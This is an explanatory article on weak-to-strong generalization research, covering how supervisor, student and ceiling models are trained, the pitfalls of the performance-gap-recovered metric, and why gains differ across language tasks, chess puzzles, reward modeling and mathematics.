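# Why weak-to-strong gains differ across language tasks, chess and other tasks

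## How weak-to-strong gains are measured

A capable machine learning model trained on the imperfect answers of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than the model it learned from, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and reported the first large study of it, done at the AI company OpenAI. The stronger model outperformed the weaker one in almost all of the experiments, but the gains varied widely. It closed about half the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach if trained on correct answers on many language benchmarks, but only roughly a tenth on one other task. Why the gains depend so much on the task is still an open question.

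Most of the models in this research are language models. Developers first pretrain such a model on a large body of text, usually by making it predict the next word. They can then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples from a single task. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The label might be "positive" for a film review, or the best move for a chess position.

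### The experiment step by step

Burns and colleagues train three models for each experiment, and later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), has kept the arrangement.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The weak supervisor predicts labels for a fresh set of examples. Its predictions are the *weak labels*, and some of them are wrong.
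3. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the *strong student*.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This copy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task with good supervision.

The researchers then test all three models on the same examples, which have known correct answers and were not used to train any of the models.

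The supervisor labels fresh examples in step 2 because models usually do better on examples they have trained on than on new ones, so labels for its own training set would contain too few errors. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, adds a fourth set of examples and uses its weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. It then uses correct labels for the student only in the final test. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, train the ceiling on the same examples as the student, so that the two differ only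 in their labels.

Researchers use the experiment to model people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that "the weak model stands in for humans", while the strong model stands in for the system they oversee. Nobody would have the correct labels for a real superhuman system, but in the experiment the researchers have them and withhold them from the student.

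Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, including their mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should beat its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the larger model much of the relevant knowledge, so the weak labels only need to bring it out. The baseline test of this idea is *naive fine-tuning*, in which the student trains on the weak labels with the ordinary loss (the penalty for departing from a label) and no added technique. Results below are for naive fine-tuning unless otherwise stated.

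### What changes in training, and what the labels contain

Before it produces an answer, a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, called the model's *representation* of the input. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) splits each model into one function that maps an input to its representation and another that maps the representation to a prediction.

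Full fine-tuning can change both. It can adjust all the network's weights, the numbers set by training, so the representation itself may change. EleutherAI and Guo and Yang use LoRA, which needs less compute and limits how far the weights can move but still alters the representation. A *linear probe* leaves the network unchanged. The researcher records the representations and trains only a linear classifier on them, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each representation and uses the total to pick an answer. Probes are fast to train and much easier to analyse mathematically.

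The choice between training a probe and fine-tuning the full model affects the student and also the ceiling, which is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. On a subset of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues, that ceiling averaged 72% with probes and 82% with full fine-tuning. They found broadly similar weak-to-strong trends with both methods, which gives some reason to apply findings from one method to the other, though not the exact numbers.

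Labels can also be hard or soft. A hard label names a single answer, while a soft label assigns a probability to each possible answer, so a supervisor that puts 70% on "yes" passes on 0.7 instead of a flat "yes". *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) notes that soft labels are more informative when they reflect the true probabilities. A weak supervisor's probabilities may not, but they still separate its near-guesses from its confident answers. In the 2023 study, the language tasks and the reward modeling task (predicting which of two chatbot responses a person prefers) used soft labels, while chess used the supervisor's most likely move as a hard label. The chess and language results therefore differ in label type as well as task.

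### Absolute gain and performance gap recovered

The simplest measure of success is the *absolute gain*, the student's test performance minus the supervisor's. The usual one is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues define as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The absolute gain is 10 percentage points. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, so PGR is 10/20, or 0.5.

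A student that copies all of its supervisor's predictions has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, as happened on 11 of the 19 kinds of artificial photo corruption tested in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). It exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, describes a training method whose students did so by 0.11 points on average. This is possible because the ceiling is the result of another training run, which may not be the best the model could do.

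A percentage point does not mean the same thing on every task. Burns and colleagues turned all their language benchmarks into balanced yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, but their chess task requires one particular move, which a random guess will almost always miss. PGR therefore divides each gain by the improvement that the same large model shows on the same task when trained on correct labels. The result still depends on the underlying score. EleutherAI computes PGR from ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, and this need not match a PGR computed from accuracy.

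Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{absolute gain} = \text{PGR} \times (\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}),$$

so a task can yield a large gain either because the student recovers much of the gap or because the gap was wide to begin with. This is how the two measures come to rank results in opposite orders. Burns and colleagues provide a clean case from image recognition. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%, and the students were linear probes on two newer image models:

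| Strong model | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 0.42 |

The second student gained almost twice as many points but recovered a smaller share of what was available to it. The same reversal occurs between tasks. When Guo and Yang used the language model Llama2-7B to supervise the larger Llama2-13B, the student gained 1.1 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and 0.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yet PGR was higher on GSM8K (0.24) than on HellaSwag (0.21), because the ceiling on GSM8K was only 1.6 points above the supervisor.

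Both rankings are valid. Accuracy is the better measure of how good the student has become, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead of PGR on the grounds that it gives more detail. PGR is the better guide to how much the label errors reduce the student's performance. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) makes a third comparison, between the student and a copy of the strong model fine-tuned directly on the limited set of correct labels. If that copy has the lower error, using the weak supervisor was not worthwhile, even if the PGR was respectable.

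### When the supervisor is close to the ceiling

PGR is unreliable when the gap in its denominator is small, because dividing by a small gap magnifies measurement noise in the student's score. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 for one student and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. These figures imply a gap of about 21 points, which made the uncertainty nearly five times larger. With a gap of 2 points, the same uncertainty in accuracy would have shifted PGR by up to 0.45 in either direction, enough to make a mediocre result look excellent.

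A small gap between the supervisor and the ceiling also makes failures look larger in PGR. With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B on GSM8K, Guo and Yang measured 11.6% for the supervisor, 12.6% for the ceiling and 9.2% for the student. The student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor, and its PGR was −2.43 because the gap was only about 1 point. On ETHICS-commonsense, a test of everyday moral judgment, a Mistral-7B student supervised by Llama2-7B scored 5.6 points below its supervisor, but its PGR was only −0.52 because the gap was 10.8 points.

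PGR is meaningless when the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling. On HellaSwag, Mistral-7B scored 89.4% as the supervisor and Llama3-8B scored 89.1% as the ceiling, while the student scored 86.6%, below both. The formula then divides one negative number by another and gives a PGR of about +9, even though the student did worse than its supervisor. Guo and Yang call the measure invalid in such cases and leave the cell empty.

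Researchers commonly avoid this problem in two ways. One is to choose models that differ widely in performance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their pair in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly because the performance gap was substantial. The other is to drop tasks with almost no gap to recover. EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets and excluded four from its further results because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them. Both approaches are sensible, but the gap still varies from task to task even with one pair of models, so some of the apparent differences between tasks could come from dividing by it.

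### Differences between models and differences between tasks

The question of when the gain is large can be about models or about tasks. A *within-task comparison* varies the models on a single task, for example to test whether a bigger student or a better supervisor leads to a higher PGR on chess puzzles. A *between-task comparison* keeps the same pair of models and varies the task, for example to find out why a supervisor teaches a student well on reading questions but badly on something else.

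Guo and Yang's results show both. Llama2-7B is the supervisor throughout, and each cell gives the PGR of a naively fine-tuned student. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Strong student | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS-commonsense | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.21 | 0.39 | −2.25 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.17 | 0.22 | −2.44 | 0.19 |

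Each column compares students on one task, and each row compares tasks for one student. The choice of student matters. On MMLU, Mistral-7B recovered more than twice the share of the performance gap that Llama3-8B did. But for every student Guo and Yang used, PGR was highest on MMLU and lowest on ETHICS-commonsense. The order of HellaSwag and GSM8K depends on the student, and it means little because the GSM8K figures rest on changes of about a point or less. The consistent results for MMLU and ETHICS-commonsense need explaining, and facts about the students alone can't explain them, because every task used the same students.

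The puzzle in the 2023 results is why gains differ between tasks. Within-task comparisons can help explain this, because changing one part of the setup on a single task can reveal a cause that also differs between tasks. Further evidence is then needed that the cause does differ between tasks, and in the direction that would explain the gains. For instance, a finding that larger students recover more of the gap on one benchmark would not explain why the same large student recovers half of the gap there and a tenth elsewhere.

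A clean comparison between tasks would change only the task. Wen and colleagues come fairly close, using one pair of models on three yes-or-no tasks about chat responses, mathematics and code. The original study, by Burns and colleagues, is further off. Besides switching from soft to hard labels, they made two passes over the training data for the language tasks, five for chess and one for reward modeling. They also stopped training early only on the language tasks, when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. They list the contrast between the language benchmarks and reward modeling as an open question, and these differences in training may explain part of it.

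## The first comparison of language tasks, chess and reward modeling

The question of why weak-to-strong gains differ dates from December 2023, when Burns and colleagues compared naive fine-tuning on three families of tasks. The method worked well on language benchmarks, unevenly on chess puzzles and poorly on reward modeling.

### The models and the tasks

Every supervisor and student in this comparison came from one series of pretrained language models, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest, GPT-4 itself, took roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues call some of the smaller models "GPT-2-level" or "3.5-level", but the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not part of the series.

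The language family consists of 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers converted them all to yes-or-no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into several examples, each asking the model whether one candidate answer was correct. For each question, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two labels were equally common. They also replaced the model's output layer, which chooses among all possible next words, with one that has only two outputs.

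The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess. The model receives the moves that led to the position, in standard chess notation, and has to write the best next move. Many puzzles take several moves to solve, but only the first one counts. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on how human players do on it, and the paper's two examples are rated 695 and 2253. Chess is the only one of the three task families that requires the model to generate its answer.

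For reward modeling, the researchers used private data from the development of ChatGPT. Each example contains a conversation that ends with a user's message, two candidate replies, and a human labeler's choice between them. The model reads the replies separately and gives each a score $r$. The difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that the labeler preferred the second reply:

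$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \sigma(r_2 - r_1), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large difference gives a probability near 0 or 1. Developers normally then train a chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Burns and colleagues skipped that step and measured only how often the model picked the same reply as the labeler.

### Results of naive fine-tuning

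Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing in all three families. The table gives PGR as a percentage, so 50% is the same as 0.5 in the formula.

| | Language tasks (median) | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak supervisor, large student | Above 20% | Near 0 | About 10% |
| Best results | Often above 50%, with the largest students | Above 40%, with small gaps between the models | Almost never above 20% |
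| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little change |

A larger student recovers a larger share of the gap on the language tasks but a smaller share on chess. With the same supervisor, accuracy on chess levels off as the student grows, and Burns and colleagues saw signs that it might eventually decline. With the smallest supervisors, chess accuracy hardly changes with student size. A better supervisor helps on both, and helps a great deal on chess.

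The ranking of the three task families depends on which supervisor and student are used. Chess does worse than reward modeling when the supervisor is very small and the student is very large, but much better when the two are close in size, so it would be a mistake to call its weak-to-strong gains "medium". Language tasks do better than reward modeling across the whole range, so that difference is harder to attribute to the choice of models.

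Burns and colleagues give two different figures for language tasks. In their introduction, they report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but their detailed results give a median of only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. These could be different pairs of models, but both passages also report nearly 80% with an auxiliary confidence loss, which suggests that they describe the same pair. "About half" probably describes the better language results rather than those at the widest gaps between supervisor and student.

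Each language figure is a median over 22 datasets. A median PGR of 50% means that half of them are at or below 50%, some perhaps far below. On some of the datasets, larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels, so the ceiling falls with size and PGR is hard to interpret. The chess and reward modeling figures each come from a single task. Reward modeling did worse than the typical language task, but some individual language tasks may have done just as badly. Tuning probably doesn't explain the good language median, since the researchers adjusted their methods on only 8 of the datasets and never on GPT-4.

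The reward modeling gains were small in absolute terms. Burns and colleagues plot all accuracies for this task on a scale from 60% to 72%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling is at most 12 percentage points, and a PGR of 10% is an improvement of at most 1.2 points. On chess, where the scale runs from 0 to 100%, the same PGR could mean a much larger gain.

The study's summary bar chart shows GPT-4 as the student for one language task and for chess, but a GPT-3.5-level student for reward modeling. The chart therefore doesn't compare tasks with the models held fixed, although the full results cover a range of student sizes for every task family.

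### Chess students that did worse than untrained models

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it doesn't show whether the student improved on what the same model could do before it saw any weak labels. This matters on chess because GPT-4's pretraining data included many chess games. The models could already solve some puzzles zero-shot (without any fine-tuning), and larger models solved more. Burns and colleagues found that some strong students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model was zero-shot.

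Suppose, for illustration, that the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the strong model solves 45% before training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is 80%. If the student solves 35% after that training, its PGR is 15/60, or 25%, even though the training lowered its accuracy by 10 points. A positive PGR on chess can therefore mean that training lowered the student's accuracy only part of the way to the supervisor's, rather than that the student learned something useful.

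Learning mostly from easy puzzles may add to the damage from wrong labels. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, these models did about as well as untrained ones, or slightly worse. A weak supervisor's correct labels are presumably also mostly for easy puzzles, so a student might lose some of its skill on hard puzzles even if it ignored every wrong label.

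It is less clear how often this happens on the language tasks. On seven of them, zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes, so the smaller students had little zero-shot ability to lose. Zero-shot accuracy improved sharply for the largest models, which are also the students with the highest PGR, and some of that PGR may reflect their zero-shot ability.

A more recent experiment, in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), shows how large this effect can be. It averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice science and common-sense benchmarks, three of which are also among the 22 datasets from 2023. The supervisor, the small open model OLMo2-1B, scored 43.1%. The strong model, OLMo2-13B, scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after naive fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, and 81.2% when trained on correct labels instead. The student's PGR is 83% even though the weak labels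 added less than 1 point of accuracy, because the same model would have a "PGR" of 81% without any training.

For this reason Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's level instead of the supervisor's, which gives 12% for the same run. Both measures are valid. Recovery from the supervisor's level measures how much better the student is than the model that taught it, while recovery from the untrained student's level measures what the training contributed. A high figure on the first measure doesn't by itself show that weak supervision produced the gain.

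On chess they had the opposite situation. Every untrained model scored 0% in their setup, so no student could fall below its starting point. Recomputed from the supervisor's accuracy, the PGR of their naive students comes out as follows:

| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 35% |
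| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |

PGR does not fall steadily with student size in either group, and the Qwen3 students recover most of the gap even though their supervisor solves only 7% of the puzzles. The pattern from 2023 is therefore not a fixed property of chess puzzles. The two results are compatible, because the largest Qwen3 student has only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, whereas the 2023 pairs differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in compute. The low Qwen3 ceilings may also matter, since a student has less to recover when training on correct labels gets it to only 40%.

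### What else differed between the three families

Besides label type, passes over the data and early stopping, the three families differed in several other ways.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Yes or no | A generated move | A choice between two replies |
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard (the likeliest move) | Soft |
| Passes over the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
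| Examples per weight update | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using held-out weak labels | No | No |
| Material in pretraining | Probably similar questions | Games by players rated 1800 or higher | None reported |

Early stopping favored the language tasks. Stopping at the best point, judged by the correct labels, would have raised their PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end and by about 10 over the method used, so that method added about 5 points. On reward modeling, stopping at the best point would have added only about 5 points. Adjusting for either effect would leave most of the difference between roughly 10% and 50%.

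The number of passes over the training data probably reduced the gain in chess. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should copy the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of language models trained on the outputs of other models, supports this. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when the training data were limited. With enough data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

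Chess students trained for many more updates than most language students, which gave them far more opportunity to copy their weak supervisors. They made five passes over 50,000 puzzles, at 32 puzzles per update, for a total of about 7,800 updates. Students on SciQ, one of the language datasets, made two passes over half of its roughly 23,000 examples, which takes only about 700 updates, or fewer with early stopping. It's hard to tell how much this lowered the chess results, because the evidence from *Distillation Scaling Laws* concerns larger amounts of data. The chess students trained on the same puzzles repeatedly, which might let them memorize particular wrong moves.

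By the same reasoning, a single pass should have helped reward modeling, if it had any effect. It might not have helped, because one pass over a very large dataset can involve more training than two passes over a small one. Still, there is no good reason to blame the low reward modeling result on too many passes.

Soft labels could help or hurt the student. They let the student give less weight to the supervisor's near-guesses, but they also describe the supervisor's behavior in more detail, which might make it easier to copy. Label type can't explain the contrast between language tasks and reward modeling, because both used soft labels. It could partly explain why chess behaves differently from both.

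The answer format has an equally uncertain effect. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, whereas a chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, most of them bad, so a weak chess supervisor can be wrong in many more ways. If its wrong moves are scattered, the student may find them hard to learn, which would help. If the supervisor keeps making the same kind of mistake, the student could learn it as easily as a consistent mistake on a yes-or-no task.

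Pretraining probably inflated the language results somewhat. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data included questions similar to those in SciQ, and they expect such knowledge to be easier to elicit than knowledge the model had to work out for itself. Substantial gains are still possible without this advantage, at least for images. In their image experiment, the DINO models had never seen a class label in pretraining, but the students built on them recovered roughly half of the gap.

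The chess results show that relevant pretraining isn't sufficient for a high PGR. The models had read games between fairly strong players, in the same notation as the puzzles, yet PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors. However, the games contain the moves people played, while the puzzles require the best move. For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison between two replies. If so, this would be a real difference between the tasks rather than a flaw in the experiment.

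Overall, the known biases make the language results look somewhat better than they should and the chess results somewhat worse. None of them clearly explains the poor results on reward modeling.

### Could noisy preference labels explain the low figure?

In reward modeling, noisy test labels may have hidden improvement in the students. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so some of the human choices in the test set are bound to be questionable. Even a perfect judge of quality would then score well below 100%, and one might expect accuracies between 60% and 72% from such data.

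Random noise does hide part of the absolute gain, but it leaves PGR unchanged. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the true labels of a yes-or-no task, and suppose that a share $e$ of the test labels, chosen at random, is flipped. The model agrees with the recorded label in two cases: it is right and the label is intact, or it is wrong and the label is flipped. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a.$$

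The term $e$ on its own is the same for every model, so it disappears when one accuracy is subtracted from another. The factor $(1-2e)$ shrinks all the differences equally:

$$\text{PGR}' = \frac{(1-2e)(a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{supervisor}})}{(1-2e)(a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{supervisor}})} = \text{PGR}.$$

This holds as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. For example, if a quarter were flipped, measured accuracies of 60% for the supervisor and 72% for the ceiling would correspond to true accuracies of 70% and 94%. A student measured at 61.2% would have a true accuracy of 72.4%. Its true gain over the supervisor would be 2.4 points, twice the measured gain of 1.2, but its PGR would be 10% either way.

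Guessing scores 50% on the language tasks and almost nothing on chess, but by the same algebra, this can't explain why their PGRs differ. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero also multiplies all the differences by the same factor, so PGR stays the same.

Noise makes PGR less precise. If a test set had 5,000 comparisons, for example, an accuracy of about 65% would have a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. This alone would add an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points to PGR if the gap were 12 points, and about 17 if it were 4 points. A single reward modeling result of 10% might therefore mean very little. But these errors push the estimate up as well as down, and Burns and colleagues found a PGR below 20% for almost every pair of models, which would be odd if the true values were around 50%.

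The argument depends on the errors being random. If labelers instead tend to prefer longer replies, even when the shorter one is better, the ceiling model might pick up this habit more fully than the small supervisor does, because it learns from the labelers directly. Part of the gap would then come from predicting the labelers' habits better, and a student that sees only the supervisor's labels might have little chance of recovering that part. The bias in the labels would make PGR low, and the algebra above does not account for it.

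Chess answers can also be systematically wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to examine moves that the Lichess data count as incorrect but that their method had rated as trustworthy. Stockfish often scored these moves higher than the official answers. A strong player can therefore lose marks on such puzzles for finding a good alternative. Unlike random label flips, these errors affect some positions and some players more than others.

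The algebra also does not cover errors in the human labels used for training. These errors can change what the supervisor and ceiling models learn, so they may raise or lower PGR even if every test label is correct.

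## Later experiments with other models and tasks

Weak-to-strong gains also vary widely by task in models from outside OpenAI, but the tasks rank differently than they did in 2023. The table below shows results for several kinds of task, all from students trained on the weak labels without any added technique. The question answering, mathematics and chess rows come from Uzunoğlu and colleagues. The preference rows are reward modeling results averaged over six datasets from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Scores are accuracies in percent.

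| Task | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor score | Student score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 52.6 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 96% |
| Question answering | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 85% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 94% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 89% |
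| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 35% |
| Preferences | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 84% |
| Preferences | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 78.6 | 80.1 | −16% |

Changing the models moves PGR by more than 50 percentage points on both chess and preferences, so the task alone is a poor guide to the result. The two image results with AlexNet as supervisor fall in the middle of this range, but they are hard to generalize from because both use linear probes and the same old supervisor.

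### Language tasks with open models

EleutherAI ran the closest repetition of the 2023 language experiments, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. These models come from different developers, whereas OpenAI's all came from one series, so the effect doesn't depend on a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a performance gap to recover, but it varied strongly between datasets even though the models and training recipe stayed the same.

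Two details limit the comparison with OpenAI's 2023 results. First, EleutherAI's default loss included an extra term that rewards confident predictions, so its headline results are not for naive fine-tuning. This probably matters little, because although the extra term beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Second, the student had only about 256 times the supervisor's pretraining compute, by EleutherAI's rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of model size. OpenAI covered a much wider range, so the replication didn't test the widest gaps.

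The four datasets that EleutherAI dropped were three of the ETHICS sets and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science facts. OpenBookQA is a surprise because the same kind of model found it much harder in another study. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models on it and got accuracies of very roughly 55% to 80%, with the 0.5B model lowest. EleutherAI used that 0.5B model as its supervisor and got an AUC above 0.999. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because accuracy here measures how often a model picks the right answer, while EleutherAI's model rated each candidate answer separately. But the difference is so large that it suggests EleutherAI's version of the questions may have given the answers away. If so, the lack of a gap between the weak and strong models isn't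 evidence of how OpenBookQA behaves as a weak-to-strong task.

EleutherAI also tried logistic regression and nearest-neighbor probes on activations from the middle layer of the untrained student. The probes did badly on many datasets but beat the fine-tuned student on a few. The broad similarity between probes and full fine-tuning in the 2023 study may therefore not hold for individual datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about using a probe to explain why a particular task did well.

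Zhou and colleagues used Qwen-1.5 models as both supervisor and student, and tested a broader set of skills with eight datasets on science, common sense, logic, time, mathematics and planning. They trained on every dataset in the same way, making two passes over the data and using the supervisor's written answer as a hard label. This removes most of the training differences that complicate the 2023 comparison. With the 0.5B model as supervisor, the average PGR was about 30%. It fell slightly as the student grew to 7B, whereas the median PGR on language tasks in 2023 rose with student size. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of improving models that already do well.

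Gains still differed between tasks under this common recipe. The most extreme case was SCAN, in which the model turns simple commands into sequences of actions. The best model reached roughly 80% on SCAN when trained on correct labels, but no student reached 50% when trained on a weaker model's labels. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, even the weakest models scored above 85%, so students had much less room to improve.

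Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the tasks affect each other when one student learns them all at once. Average performance was about the same as when separate students learned one task each. Using worse labels for mathematics, or leaving mathematics out, had little effect on the other tasks. The same was true of the common-sense and logic datasets. A poor result on one task therefore can't be attributed to the others in the mixture, at least for these eight tasks.

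Positive gains on language tasks are the most widely repeated result in this literature, though Guo and Yang found losses on ETHICS-commonsense. It seems safe to say that a typical language benchmark yields a positive gain, and that the size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Question answering and chess with the same models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the same students on question answering and on chess, supervised by the same small base models, so this is one of the better comparisons between tasks. The table gives PGR and recovery measured from the untrained student's level.

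| Supervisor and student | PGR, question answering | PGR, chess | Recovery from untrained, question answering | Recovery from untrained, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | 85% | 35% | 48% | 70% |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 83% | 38% | 12% | 70% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 94% | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 93% | 68% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B | 96% | 89% | 82% | 91% |
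| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 97% | 95% | 87% | 95% |

PGR is higher on question answering for all six pairs, but recovery from the untrained level is higher on chess for five of them. Which task has the larger weak-to-strong gain therefore depends on the starting point from which the gain is measured.

The reversal happens because the larger models could already answer most of the questions. Before any training, the four Qwen3 students had closed between 69% and 78% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on question answering, so weak labels could add little to PGR. On chess, untrained models of every size scored exactly 0%, probably because they did not write their moves in the required format rather than because they knew no chess. If so, the chess figures in the last column partly reflect learning the format, which is much easier than learning to find good moves.

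Another control used students the same size as their supervisor. OLMo2-1B, trained on chess labels from an OLMo2-1B supervisor, scored 34.7%, which is 6.2 points above the supervisor. The 7B student gained 8.5 points from the same supervisor, only 2.3 more, so most of the OLMo2 gain on chess did not require a stronger model. With Qwen3, a 0.6B student gained 3.7 points and an 8B student gained 26.8, so most of the gain did depend on the larger student. Describing both results as "weak-to-strong gains on chess" hides this difference.

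Unlike in the original experiment, the supervisors for question answering seem to have skipped the standard first step of fine-tuning on correct answers. Their scores (43.1% for OLMo2-1B and 52.6% for Qwen3-0.6B) are identical to those of the same models before training. In the same-size comparison, OLMo2-1B trained on its own labels and improved from 43.1% to 49.0%, close to the 49.6% it reached on correct ones. A supervisor that has not yet learned the task's format leaves a wide gap that training on almost any reasonable labels can partly close, so the high PGRs on question answering are less impressive than they look.

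### Mathematics

Results in mathematics depend at least as much on the training method as on the subject. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3 students on olympiad-level problems and tested them on AIME, an American competition for school students. They used reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own solutions and training makes it more likely to produce solutions like those whose final answer matches the label. Naive students recovered most of the gap.

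| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor score | Untrained student | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.9 | 82% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 10.9 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 83% |

In the last three rows, the student is always the 8B model. The supervisor's AIME score rises from 4.3% to 18.9% across these rows, but the student's score varies by no more than 1.2 points. The student learned about as much from a model that solves almost none of the test problems as it did from a copy of itself. AIME is harder than many training sets, so the weak labels may have been better than the 4.3% score suggests. Even so, training seems to have drawn out skills the student already had more than it passed on information from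 the supervisor.

By contrast, PGR never exceeded 0.24 when Guo and Yang fine-tuned models on GSM8K with a Llama2-7B supervisor. GSM8K problems are far easier than AIME problems, so difficulty alone would predict a higher PGR on GSM8K. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the student never has to imitate a weaker model's working. The models also differ, and Guo and Yang's performance gaps were small enough to make PGR unreliable. The explanation remains a plausible guess because no experiment varies only the training method.

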